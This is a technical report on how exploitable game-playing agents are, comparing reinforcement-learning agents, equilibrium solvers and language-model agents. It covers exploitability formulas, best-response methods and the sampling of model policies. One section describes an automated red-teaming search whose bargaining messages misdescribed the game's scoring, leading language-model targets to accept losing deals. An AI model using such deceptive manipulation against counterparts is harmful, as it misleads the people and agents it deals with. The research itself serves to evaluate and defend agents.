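# Strategy-proofness of language-model agents compared with other learned game-playing agents

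## What would it mean for a game-playing agent to be strategy-proof?

In economics, the rules of an auction or an election are strategy-proof if nobody can gain by lying about what they want. People who build game-playing programs care about a related question, whether an opponent who studies a program can profit at its expense. The question matters more now that people hand bidding, bargaining and pricing to agents built on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. Older game-playing programs either learned one game by trial and error or computed a solution to it, and researchers have fairly good tools for measuring how much those programs can lose to a determined opponent. These tools are awkward to apply to language models, partly because "strategy-proof" has no settled meaning when it describes a player rather than a set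 of rules.

### Games, policies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players choose actions and their combined choices determine each player's payoff, such as money, points or a win. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can observe. A poker player sees its own cards and the bets but not its opponent's hand, so its policy must give the same probabilities in situations that differ only in the cards it can't see.

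In the simple game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar from the other player if the coins agree and pays a dollar if they differ, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. If the matcher shows heads 60 percent of the time, the other player's best response, meaning the policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent, is to show tails every time. It then wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, a profit of 20 cents a round. If the matcher switches to an even mix of heads and tails, the other player averages zero whatever it does. When both mix evenly, neither can gain by changing only its own policy. Game theorists call a set of policies with that property a Nash equilibrium.

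A dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative whatever the other players do, so a player who has one need not guess what the others will choose. Matching pennies has no dominant strategy, but the prisoner's dilemma does. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more against either choice (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both players defect and earn 1 each instead of 3. The game is general-sum because both players can gain or lose together. It is also a social dilemma because each player gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does.

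### Three kinds of player

A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts from random play and shifts its policy towards whatever earned reward. In two-player games it tends to practise through self-play, against current or earlier copies of itself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, is a famous example. The goal is explicit, since a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and training produces a policy for that one game. But the agent has become good against versions of itself, and it may still make a terrible move in a position that self-play never reached.

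Equilibrium solvers compute a strategy, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent learns one through practice. The standard method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), passes through the game repeatedly and tallies regret at each decision, which is how much more the player would have earned with the best fixed alternative in hindsight. It then moves probability towards the actions with high regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the policies from all the passes approaches a Nash equilibrium. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) cites two poker programs, DeepStack and Libratus, that beat professional players and also carry a theoretical guarantee of convergence to equilibrium. That guarantee needs some care in practice, because two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, so a solver has to simplify the game or work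 out parts of it as play reaches them.

A language-model agent reads a description of the game and writes an answer, which software turns into a move. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, describes how such agents differ from traditional reinforcement-learning agents: their objectives are implicit, their networks are far larger, and their training is mostly self-supervised learning on text that humans wrote. They also tend to show many of those humans' cognitive biases. The prompt, the memory and any tools count as part of the player, because changing them changes the play. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six current models to pick one of two letters with stated probabilities. None did so reliably on its own, but access to a random-number generator brought them much closer. The same model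 with and without that tool therefore counts here as two different players. Developers can also train a language model further by reinforcement learning on a game's reward, which produces a hybrid of the two kinds of agent.

### A property of rules

"Strategy-proof" is an economists' term that did not originally refer to game-playing programs. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, called a decision scheme strategy-proof if it makes it logically impossible for anyone to gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, gives the modern version, in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a best response regardless of what the other players do.

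The textbook case is the second-price sealed-bid auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 10 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 8, a truthful bid of 10 wins at a price of 8, for a gain of 2. A bid of 12 would also win at 8, for the same gain, while a bid of 7 would lose and miss that gain. If the best rival bid is 11, a truthful bid loses and the bidder pays nothing, while a bid of 12 wins at 11, for a loss of 1. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, a truthful bidder never gains anything. To gain, the bidder has to guess how far below 10 they can bid and still win.

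Whether a set of rules has this property is a matter of logic, and people get it wrong. Li recounts that Google advertised its early ad auctions as strategy-proof when they were not, and that the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals once made the same mistake about its own algorithm. Nor does the property make anyone play well. In a 1987 experiment that Li describes, prices in second-price auctions landed where truthful bidding would put them no more than 20 percent of the time, even though each subject played 30 rounds. (Whether learned agents find the truthful bid is a separate empirical matter.)

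Strategy-proof rules ensure that a truthful bidder could not have done better with another bid, but they do not protect its payoff from the other bidders. If the bidder with a value of 10 faces a single rival who values the object at 3 and bids 3, the bidder gains 7. If the rival spitefully bids 9 instead, the bidder still wins but gains only 1, and the rival pays nothing. The economists' concept therefore cannot be applied to players unchanged, because someone worried about an agent's losses to a hostile opponent wants a guaranteed minimum payoff for the agent.

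### A working definition for players

This report uses its own working definition, not one from the literature. An agent is strategy-proof to within ε against a stated class of opponents if none of them can push its expected payoff more than ε below a stated baseline. In symbols, u(π, σ) ≥ B − ε for every opponent σ in the class, where u(π, σ) is the agent's expected payoff when it plays policy π against σ, and B is the baseline, which may be fixed or depend on σ.

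The closest precedent for the working definition is a set of criteria for learning algorithms in Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their safety criterion requires that, after enough rounds and with high probability, a learner's average payoff come within ε of its security value against any opponent. The security value is the most that a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. They also require near-optimal payoffs against a class of opponents that the analyst chooses. The working definition keeps the tolerance ε and the adjustable class of opponents, and makes the baseline adjustable too.

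Every two-player zero-sum game has a value v*, the expected payoff that an equilibrium policy guarantees against any opponent. The obvious way to apply the definition to such a game is to use v* as the baseline and allow all opponents. The most damaging opponent is then the best response to π, written b(π), and the smallest ε that satisfies the definition is v* − u(π, b(π)), which is called the agent's exploitability. In matching pennies, v* is 0, and the player who chooses heads 60 percent of the time has an exploitability of 20 cents a round, its average loss against a best response. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. In large games nobody can compute b(π), so researchers train an opponent and treat its winnings as a lower bound on exploitability.

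Allowing every possible opponent makes the test severe, but also crude in that it can score a strong agent the same as a hopeless one. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses only to one particularly clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. The strong agent is clearly the better player, yet both are maximally exploitable because some opponent beats each of them every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore also consider how much training an opponent needs to find the win. The definition can capture this difference by specifying the class of opponents. The resigning agent fails against any class, while the strong agent fails only if the class includes opponents with the skill, computing time or access to discover the winning line.

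### Why the baseline is a choice

Games that are not zero-sum have no equivalent of v*. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier illustrates the problem. The tit-for-tat policy cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

| Policy | Against a constant defector | Against a constant cooperator | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |
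| Always defect | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Best achievable | 10 | 50 | 32 |

The security value, the most a player can guarantee itself, is 10, because defecting guarantees 1 point a round and no strategy guarantees more. Always-defect meets this value exactly, while always-cooperate can fall 10 short. Tit-for-tat falls at most 1 short against any opponent. It earns 0 only in a round where the opponent switches from cooperation to defection, and before the opponent can switch again, it has to cooperate in a round where tit-for-tat is retaliating, which earns tit-for-tat 5. By this standard both always-defect and tit-for-tat look excellent, and always-defect looks slightly better, even though it forgoes 16 points against a partner that reciprocates cooperation.

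A higher baseline is 30, the payoff from steady mutual cooperation. But no policy can earn more than 10 against an opponent who always defects, so if all opponents are allowed, every agent falls short of this baseline by at least 20. The baseline makes sense only for a narrower class of opponents, such as those who cooperate when the agent does.

A third candidate is the best achievable payoff against the opponent actually present. It is the closest to the economists' idea, since a truthful bidder in a second-price auction has zero shortfall by this measure against any opponents. In the dilemma, the ranking of strategies depends on the opponents. Against a constant cooperator and a constant defector, always-defect has no shortfall, while tit-for-tat forgoes 20 points by not exploiting the cooperator. If the opponents are a constant defector and a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat's worst shortfall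 is 2 and always-defect's is 18.

Regret, which CFR minimizes, is a bad substitute here because it measures what a different choice would have earned if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 30, while constant defection against the same ten cooperative moves would have earned 50, so its regret is 20. But the agent could not have earned 50, because tit-for-tat would have retaliated. Powers and Shoham also object that a learner that must keep its regret low would have to defect against tit-for-tat at every step.

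Some researchers compare the agent's score with its opponent's instead. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, ask in which games nobody can out-earn a tit-for-tat player. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses 9 to 14 because it is betrayed once, and in this game it can never trail by more. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) proves a similar result for a rule that copies the opponent's action after that action has earned more. In any symmetric game with two actions each, the opponent comes out ahead of this rule in at most one round. Equal scores are a strange goal in a general-sum game, though, since two constant defectors also score equally, with only 10 points each.

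In general-sum games, an agent can play its part of an equilibrium flawlessly and still not be guaranteed the equilibrium payoff. One version of matching pennies in Foster's experiment is general-sum. The matcher earns $80 if both players choose their first action, $20 if both choose their second and $10 otherwise, while the other player earns $20 for a mismatch and $10 for a match. In equilibrium, the matcher chooses its first action half the time and has an expected payoff of $18.75. But the other player can always choose its second action without lowering its own expected payoff, and the matcher then averages only $15. If the matcher instead chose its first action with probability one in eight, its expected payoff would be $18.75 whatever the other player did.

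The right baseline depends on what the person deploying the agent fears. If they worry that it will make ruinous concessions, the security value or the payoff from walking away is a suitable baseline. Both are far too low if they need the agent to close good deals.

### Harm to the victim, gain to the exploiter

In a zero-sum game, an opponent's gain equals the agent's loss, so an experiment that measures one also measures the other. In general-sum games the two can differ. Suppose the baseline in the ten-round dilemma is 30 points each. A constant defector playing against always-cooperate raises its own total to 50 and reduces the victim's to 0, which is exploitation in the everyday sense. Against tit-for-tat, the same defector reduces the victim's total from 30 to 9 but also loses 16 points itself, finishing with 14. An opponent interested only in its own score would never do this, but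 a rival that wants to eliminate the agent might.

Language models sometimes harm others without profiting themselves. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) classifies their broken public promises by who gained and who was hurt. Models broke promises at an average rate of 38.4 percent when doing so would benefit them and hurt the group, and 19.3 percent when it would hurt both. A test that recorded only the promise-breaker's profit would miss the harm to others in the second kind of case.

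According to *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024), an opponent can often manipulate a learning agent, lowering the learner's payoff, but in some games, including some that model contracts, both players do better when the learner can be manipulated. An opponent's extra profit is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the learner's payoff is measured too.

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) measures both how much an opponent can gain from exploiting a language-model agent and how much the agent loses. The agent was held fixed while an automated search improved its bargaining opponent, using only the opponent's profit as a signal. In one game, the players divide 100 points, each has a private cost of 30, and either can walk away with 0. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the search raised the opponent's average surplus from 20.5 to 65, a gain of 44.5. The target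 ended at −25, which is 25 below what it would get by walking away and 45 below its share of an even split of the 40 points at stake. A search for profit may also miss ways of hurting the target that do not benefit the opponent, so these results are weak evidence about purely spiteful opponents.

### Four routes of manipulation

An opponent can get at an agent in several ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

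The classic way to exploit an agent is to keep its policy fixed while an opponent searches for situations in which it plays badly or predictably. In the $80 version of Foster's game, all six models, when allowed to reason, chose the first action as matcher in 95 percent or more of their replies. An opponent who knew this could earn at least $19.50, instead of the $15 it expects in equilibrium, just by always choosing its second action. The model would be left with $10.50 or less. These amounts are calculated from recorded choices, not observed in a live match. Reinforcement-learning agents have the same kind of weakness in much larger games. Timbers and colleagues, for example, trained an opponent that learned to exploit their own version of AlphaZero.

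An opponent can exploit predictable generosity without finding a hidden flaw. Always-cooperate plays sensibly with a friendly partner and earns 30 points, but it is vulnerable because it cooperates whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat removes most of this weakness by retaliating, though an opponent who knows that the tenth round is the last can defect then without being punished, finishing with 32 points to tit-for-tat's 27. Preventing this would require defecting first, and if both players reason this way, cooperation can unravel backwards from the last round.

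An opponent can steer an agent that adapts by choosing moves partly for what they teach it. Powers and Shoham built a learner that yields to a policy named Bully in games such as Chicken. In this game, if one player dares and the other yields, the first earns 4 and the other earns 1. Both earn 2 if they both yield and nothing if they both dare. Bully keeps daring until the learner learns that yielding is its best response, and the learner then earns 1 a round while Bully keeps daring. The learner still passes the usual tests, because it earns its security value and plays a best response to its opponent.

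Learning theory has a definition of a non-manipulable learner, but meeting it would not protect a learner from Bully. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) counts a learner as non-manipulable if an opponent cannot secure a lasting advantage over its Stackelberg value, which is what the opponent would earn by committing openly to one fixed policy and letting the learner respond. Learners with vanishing swap regret meet this definition. In hindsight, they could have gained almost nothing by replacing every use of one action with some other action. (Games with private information or several successive moves need stronger conditions.) In Chicken, the Stackelberg value is the full 4 that Bully takes, so the guarantee rules out extra profit from shifting, deceptive play but still allows plain bullying. Non-manipulability is still attractive in practice because, as *Non-manipulability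 and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) points out, a learner's task is much simpler in a game that stays the same every round than against an opponent who keeps changing its play to manipulate the learner.

An opponent can mislead an agent through messages only if the agent can read them. A poker solver reads only cards and bets, so an opponent can bluff with a bet but cannot tell it that the rules have changed. A language-model agent receives both the rules and the opponent's remarks as text, and has to work out which to trust. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, some of the attackers misdescribed the game itself, including how it was scored, and targets accepted deals that left them worse off than refusing would have. Reading the payoffs correctly is enough to see that such a deal is bad, without predicting the opponent's behaviour. The routes can also be combined. These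 attackers used messages to mislead their targets, and found those messages through repeated trials against a frozen target, much as one would search for a line of play that beats a chess program.

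## How is exploitability measured?

Measuring exploitability is hard mainly because it requires finding the agent's worst possible opponent. A computer can calculate this best response exactly in small games, but in large games researchers settle for an opponent that is good at beating the agent. Language models are even harder to measure because researchers can't simply look up their move probabilities.

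### The formulas

Many games treat the two seats differently, so an agent needs a policy for each, π₁ and π₂. Its shortfall in seat i is

δᵢ = vᵢ* − uᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ)),

which is the earlier formula for exploitability applied to a single seat. NashConv is the sum δ₁ + δ₂. For the agent as a whole, exploitability is half of that, the average shortfall per seat.

The values v* are usually unknown, since finding them is about as hard as solving the game. In a zero-sum game v₁* = −v₂*, so they cancel, and NashConv equals what a best responder wins from π₁ plus what a best responder wins from π₂. Researchers can therefore score an agent without knowing the equilibrium.

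For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock 50 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 20 percent. A win scores 1 and a loss scores -1.

| Opponent | Opponent's average result per round |
|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 |
| Always rock | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Always scissors | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Equal mix of all three | 0 |

The best response to this player is to always play paper, which gains an average of 0.3 a round. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is also 0.3 a round. NashConv adds the figures for both seats, which are identical here, so it is 0.6.

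Published figures use different conventions. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) reports half of NashConv, as above. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses "exploitability" to mean all of NashConv. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides NashConv by twice the range of payoffs, so that scores run from 0 to 1. The same rock-paper-scissors player would score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.15 under these three conventions.

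### Why match results mislead

Suppose this player enters a tournament against constant rock, constant scissors and an equal mix. It beats constant rock by 0.1 a round, beats constant scissors by 0.2 and ties with the equal mix. It would finish ahead of the equal mix, which ties with everyone and is the only unexploitable player in the tournament. The results would not show that constant paper would beat this player by 0.3 a round.

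Playing against an equilibrium player is a particularly poor way to detect weakness, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to punish mistakes. Caen and colleagues show this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds that researchers use because it is small enough for computers to solve. One of their test opponents, a "maniac" that raised far too often, had an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds a hand (a big blind is the standard unit of stakes in poker). An equilibrium policy won only 0.018 big blinds a hand from it, while their own agent, trained to spot and punish such habits, won 0.839 on the same deals.

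Timbers and colleagues found a less extreme version of this with a reinforcement-learning agent they trained for 100,000 games of Leduc using A2C, a standard algorithm. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player choosing at random. When it played a near-perfect policy computed by CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, it lost 0.72 chips a game. A best responder would have won an average of 2.39, so the match revealed only about 30 percent of the agent's weakness. The same comparison in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, revealed 87 percent, and nobody could tell from the match alone how much of the weakness it had revealed.

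### Computing the best response exactly

The exact method holds the agent's policy fixed, which makes the agent part of the environment and leaves the opponent with a one-player problem. A program records the agent's action probabilities in every situation the agent could face. It then works backwards from the ends of the game, where the payoffs are known, and keeps the most profitable action at each of the opponent's decisions.

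The opponent in this calculation knows the agent's policy but not its cards, so the program has to calculate how likely the agent is to hold each hand. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have a king, a queen or a jack. It always raises with a king, raises half the time with a queen and never raises with a jack. After a raise, it has a king with probability 2/3 and a queen with probability 1/3. The opponent must pick the one action that does best on average against those two hands. If the program let the opponent choose a separate action for each hand, the result would overstate the exploitability.

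*NashDreamer* (2026) introduces a reinforcement-learning method for games with hidden information. To measure exploitability, it extracts the learned policy at every decision point, then enumerates every chance event with its true probability instead of sampling. The resulting NashConv is exact for the extracted policy.

Timbers and colleagues report that computing a best response to a stored policy takes 30 microseconds in Leduc, which has 936 distinct situations. The calculation is barely feasible in two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed and there are around 10^14 decision points. It is infeasible in the no-limit game.

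### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed local best response, an opponent for no-limit hold'em that looks only one action ahead. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the agent might hold. After each of the agent's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the agent would have acted that way with that hand, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

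On its own turn, it estimates what each action is worth on the assumption that nobody will bet again. It deals out all the possible remaining cards to find its chance of winning, w. If there is nothing to call, checking is worth w times the pot. For a bet of size a, the value is

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × a],

where f is the probability that the agent folds to the bet and w′ is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and w is 0.4, so that checking is worth 4. The agent would fold to a 10-chip bet 60 percent of the time, and w′ is 0.25. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5, so local best response bets.

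This simple opponent, local best response, beat the best poker programs of the time by large margins. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the matches between the top three programs were all decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the programs that came second and third, along with two older ones, and local best response won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. The rankings also differed. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but Act1 lost less to local best response.

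The results of local best response depend heavily on its settings. Against a 2013 program called Hyperborean, it won 5,062 thousandths a hand when it considered 56 bet sizes but didn't bet until the last two betting rounds. When it could bet from the start, it won only 619, because it greedily made big bets before it had learned much about Hyperborean's cards. Another program distinguished every hand but had planned for very few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 thousandths a hand to it when using only those sizes, even though a full best response with the same options would have won 90. When it used all 56 sizes late in the hand, it won 2,403.

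Poker researchers still use the technique. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) applies it with four actions (fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in) and has it check and call through the first two rounds. Each saved version of the agent took about 12 processor-hours to test.

### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Local best response works only in poker, because it relies on a poker player's rule of thumb for valuing a position. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule of thumb with learning. They call the result approximate best response, and it is the standard reference for the general method:

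1. Freeze the agent, so that the exploiter faces a one-player problem.
2. At each of the exploiter's decisions, sample hidden states, such as the agent's cards, in proportion to how likely they are given the agent's policy and its play so far.
3. Simulate many continuations from those states, with a neural network steering the search and estimating how promising each position is.
4. Play the move that the search favours, and record the outcome of the game.
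5. Train the network to predict the search's choices and the outcomes, then repeat with the improved network.

After training, the exploiter's average winnings in the two seats replace the exact values in the NashConv formula. In Leduc, the exploiter recovered 4.46 of the A2C agent's exact NashConv of 4.78, or about 93 percent. Against a random player, it recovered 86 percent.

They also compared the two methods in a much larger version of hold'em, using simple opponents whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against random play, the learned exploiter recovered 99 percent of the opponent's exploitability and local best response recovered 65 percent. Against a player that always calls, the learned exploiter recovered 69 percent and local best response 99 percent. Local best response assumes that nobody will bet or fold later in the hand, which is true of a player that always calls.

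Learning an approximate best response is much slower than calculating an exact one where that is possible. The Leduc runs took about 150 seconds each, roughly 5 million times as long as the exact method. But approximate best response can also be used on games such as Go, where exact calculation is infeasible.

### A lower bound, and what it cost to find

Any opponent that researchers find is a legal player of the game, so its true average winnings can't exceed a best response's and may be much lower. If an exploiter wins an average of 0.2 a round, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.2. If it wins nothing, the agent may have no weakness to exploit, or the exploiter may have failed to find one. For example, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter failed against the better-trained versions of their chess agent, and they suspect this was because it never won a game it could learn from.

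Similarly, if one exploiter takes 0.3 from agent A and another takes 0.1 from agent B, A is not necessarily the weaker agent. The first exploiter may just have been better suited to its opponent than the second was.

The other measure that Timbers and colleagues consider is how much training the exploiter needs. This can distinguish between agents that lose equally badly. If one agent's exploiter needs an hour of training and another's needs a month, the second agent is much harder to exploit. The most informative way to report exploitability is a curve showing the exploiter's winnings at each level of training.

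Another refinement is to divide an agent's winnings from each opponent by what an exact best response would win, as *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does for poker agents trained to exploit weak play. This separates the agent's skill at exploiting from the opponent's weakness, but it requires a game small enough to solve.

### What a language model says it would play

All these methods assume that a program can query the agent's policy and get back a list of action probabilities. A reinforcement-learning agent's network outputs that list directly. With a language-model agent, researchers have to ask the model what it would do or watch what it does, and the two approaches can give very different results.

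Nie and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, payoff tables for zero-sum games without familiar names and asked it to state a mixed strategy for each side, which let them compute NashConv exactly. Even counting the best of four attempts, the model got within their threshold (0.10 on their 0-to-1 scale) in 34 percent of games with two actions per side, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. A simple rule that picks the single action with the best worst case did better at every size. The scores also depend on whether a model formats its answers correctly. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored close to zero because it produced usable output only 8 percent of the time, so its score reveals little about its grasp of strategy.

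A model can also state a perfect strategy and then fail to play it. Foster read a random sample of replies from models playing his versions of matching pennies. In all 28 sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for one particular action. In one, the model wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but that it had to pick something. Scoring the stated strategy would have given these models an exploitability of zero, but whether an opponent can profit depends on the strategy they play. *Failure to Mix* (2025) also finds that language models struggle to choose in line with requested probabilities.

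### Estimating a policy from samples

To find that policy, researchers send the same prompt many times and count the replies, which introduces sampling error. Suppose a tester plays paper against the rock-paper-scissors player for 100 rounds. In each round, the tester scores +1, 0 or −1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The variance is 0.7 − 0.3² = 0.61, so the standard deviation is 0.78 and the standard error after 100 rounds is 0.78/√100, or about 0.08. The true average score is 0.3, but a typical 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.45. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.03 would take about 2,600 rounds.

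A subtler error occurs when the tester uses the same 100 replies both to choose the best counter and to estimate its winnings. Even a player that mixes its moves perfectly equally will, by chance, play some move slightly more often than the others in 100 rounds. The best counter to those replies would appear to win about 0.08 a round on average, although the player has no weakness. With enough possible counters and few enough replies, this error can make any agent look exploitable.

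Foster avoids this by splitting the replies to each prompt in half. He uses one half to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action earns. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over all his versions of the game, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | No random-number tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
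| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |

This is a best-response test of current models, and every model tested failed it without the tool. One limit is that the opponent was only calculated from recorded replies and never played a live game. Another is that some versions of the game are not zero-sum, so the opponent's gain may differ from the model's loss.

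The cost of queries limits the number of replies, which widens the intervals. Foster ran the three open-weight models on his own hardware and collected 40 replies per prompt, but he limited the three commercial models to 10 to save money. That left five replies per prompt to choose a counter-strategy and five to score it. He also estimated how much an opponent could gain if it knew each model's exact probabilities. The interval for this gain was 0 to 14.3 percent for Haiku with the tool and 0 to 18.5 percent for Luna. These results are consistent with both models being safe from exploitation, but they don't establish it.

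Bigger games require many more queries. Local best response needs to know how likely the agent is to fold each possible hand to each bet it considers. With two bet sizes and 100 replies per hand, a single decision could take about 265,000 queries. The number of queries is the only obstacle, since Lisý and Bowling showed that the method still gives a valid lower bound when it estimates probabilities from samples, provided that the agent's actual move is a new sample. Against one program, they used only 10 samples per situation and still won 1.981 big blinds per hand.

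An attacker uses fewer resources if it keeps whatever has worked without ever querying probabilities, as in Wang and colleagues' bargaining experiments with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Wording, history and settings

A reinforcement-learning agent for matching pennies receives no names for its actions, but a language model's choices can depend heavily on how the actions are presented. In the symmetric version of Foster's game, where both sides should mix evenly, Gemma 4 with reasoning chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the matcher. Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts, so the model's choices split 50–50 overall, which looks like equilibrium play. At the lowest stakes, an opponent who knew the order could earn $20 every time, instead of the $15 it expects in equilibrium. An opponent who didn't know the order could expect no more than $15, so averaging over prompts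 before computing the best response would have shown no weakness.

Action labels and prize amounts also affect the models' choices. When answering without reasoning, Nemotron picked an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. In one role, Gemma 4 chose the same action 21 percent of the time when the base prize was $10, 40 percent at $100 and 25 percent at $1,000, although multiplying all the prizes by ten doesn't change the game strategically.

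Conversely, a model that sees its history can choose each option at the right frequency and still be predictable. In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told the models to choose between two letters with equal probability and showed them their own earlier choices. Five of the six chose each letter about half the time, but they switched letters between 80 and 99 percent of the time. A test that only counted how often each option was chosen would miss this pattern. In matching pennies with a dollar at stake, an opponent who bet on the switch would make an average of 80 cents a round against a model that switched 90 percent of the time.

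An agent that remembers earlier rounds has to be tested on whole sequences of rounds, because the exploiter's best move may lose now but set up a predictable response later. Clearing the agent's memory after each round makes the test far easier, but the result applies only to an agent without memory.

Sampling settings also change the policy. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far models' play is from equilibrium in small games. In one game, an 8-billion-parameter model's average distance was 0.86 (standard deviation 0.70) over three runs with ordinary random sampling, and 1.39 when it always gave its most likely answer. More randomness does not always bring play closer to equilibrium, however, as Foster found that higher settings pushed choices towards an even split even when the equilibrium was far from even.

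*String Seed of Thought* (2025) tests a language model at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that look for patterns in its past moves. With an ordinary prompt, the model had biases that the programs could exploit. Telling it to write a random string first and derive its move from that string largely fixed this, without any outside tool.

### Free text and moving targets

If players can send messages, the opponent has too many options to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 fragments, compared with 10^160 decision points in no-limit hold'em. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, but no one knows in advance which of the rest will work on a given model. Any search covers only a tiny part of the space, so the lower bound it gives on exploitability may be far below the true value.

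Hosted models are also harder to test because the provider can change them. Every method above starts by freezing the agent, and researchers can be certain they have done so only if they hold the model's weights. Foster notes that the commercial providers in his study reveal neither the weights nor all of the sampling settings. If an exploit fails a month later, the model may have improved, a setting may have changed, or the first result may have been luck. Saving the raw replies at least lets others recheck the original calculation.

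These difficulties help explain why most evaluations of language models in games report match results. In *Game Arena*, a careful example, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play two-player no-limit hold'em. Each pair played 20,000 hands, and every deal appeared twice with the seats swapped so that neither side benefited from better cards. Because a model sees all the earlier hands in its block of 100, the researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole blocks instead of treating hands as independent. The 900,000 hands measure only how the models fare against one another. None of the players was built to find the others' weaknesses, although the prompt did allow them to depart from equilibrium play to exploit an opponent's habits.

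### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers would have to test two kinds of agent in the same game with the same rules, including those for illegal moves, to show that one is harder to exploit. In *Game Arena*, a poker player that makes two illegal moves in a row has to check or fold, while a chess player that keeps making them loses the game. A reinforcement-learning agent usually can't make an illegal move. If the game allows messages, a poker solver will ignore them, and researchers should state whether they count that as an advantage of the solver or as a difference between the games.

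A fair comparison requires exploiters with equal resources. *NashPG* (2025) compares several reinforcement-learning methods, and in games too large for exact calculation it gives the exploiter the same training budget against every agent. This is harder to do across different kinds of agent, since a small network answers in microseconds and a reasoning model may take minutes. Training each exploiter for the same number of games would then take very different amounts of compute, so a study should report both the number of games and the compute used.

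Exploiters should also have the same access to each kind of agent, because one that can read a reinforcement-learning agent's probabilities has an advantage over one that sees only a language model's replies. Researchers could restrict both exploiters to replies, or they could use an open-weight language model and read its probabilities directly. Reading them is straightforward when the model answers with a single letter. If the model reasons first, the probability of the final letter depends on the preceding reasoning, so researchers would still need many samples.

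Exploitability should not be measured against a fixed panel of opponents, because an agent tuned against known opponents can look robust until someone trains a new one. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use language models to write game-playing programs. They regularly replace the benchmark opponent with the current champion because programs otherwise adapt to the quirks of a fixed opponent.

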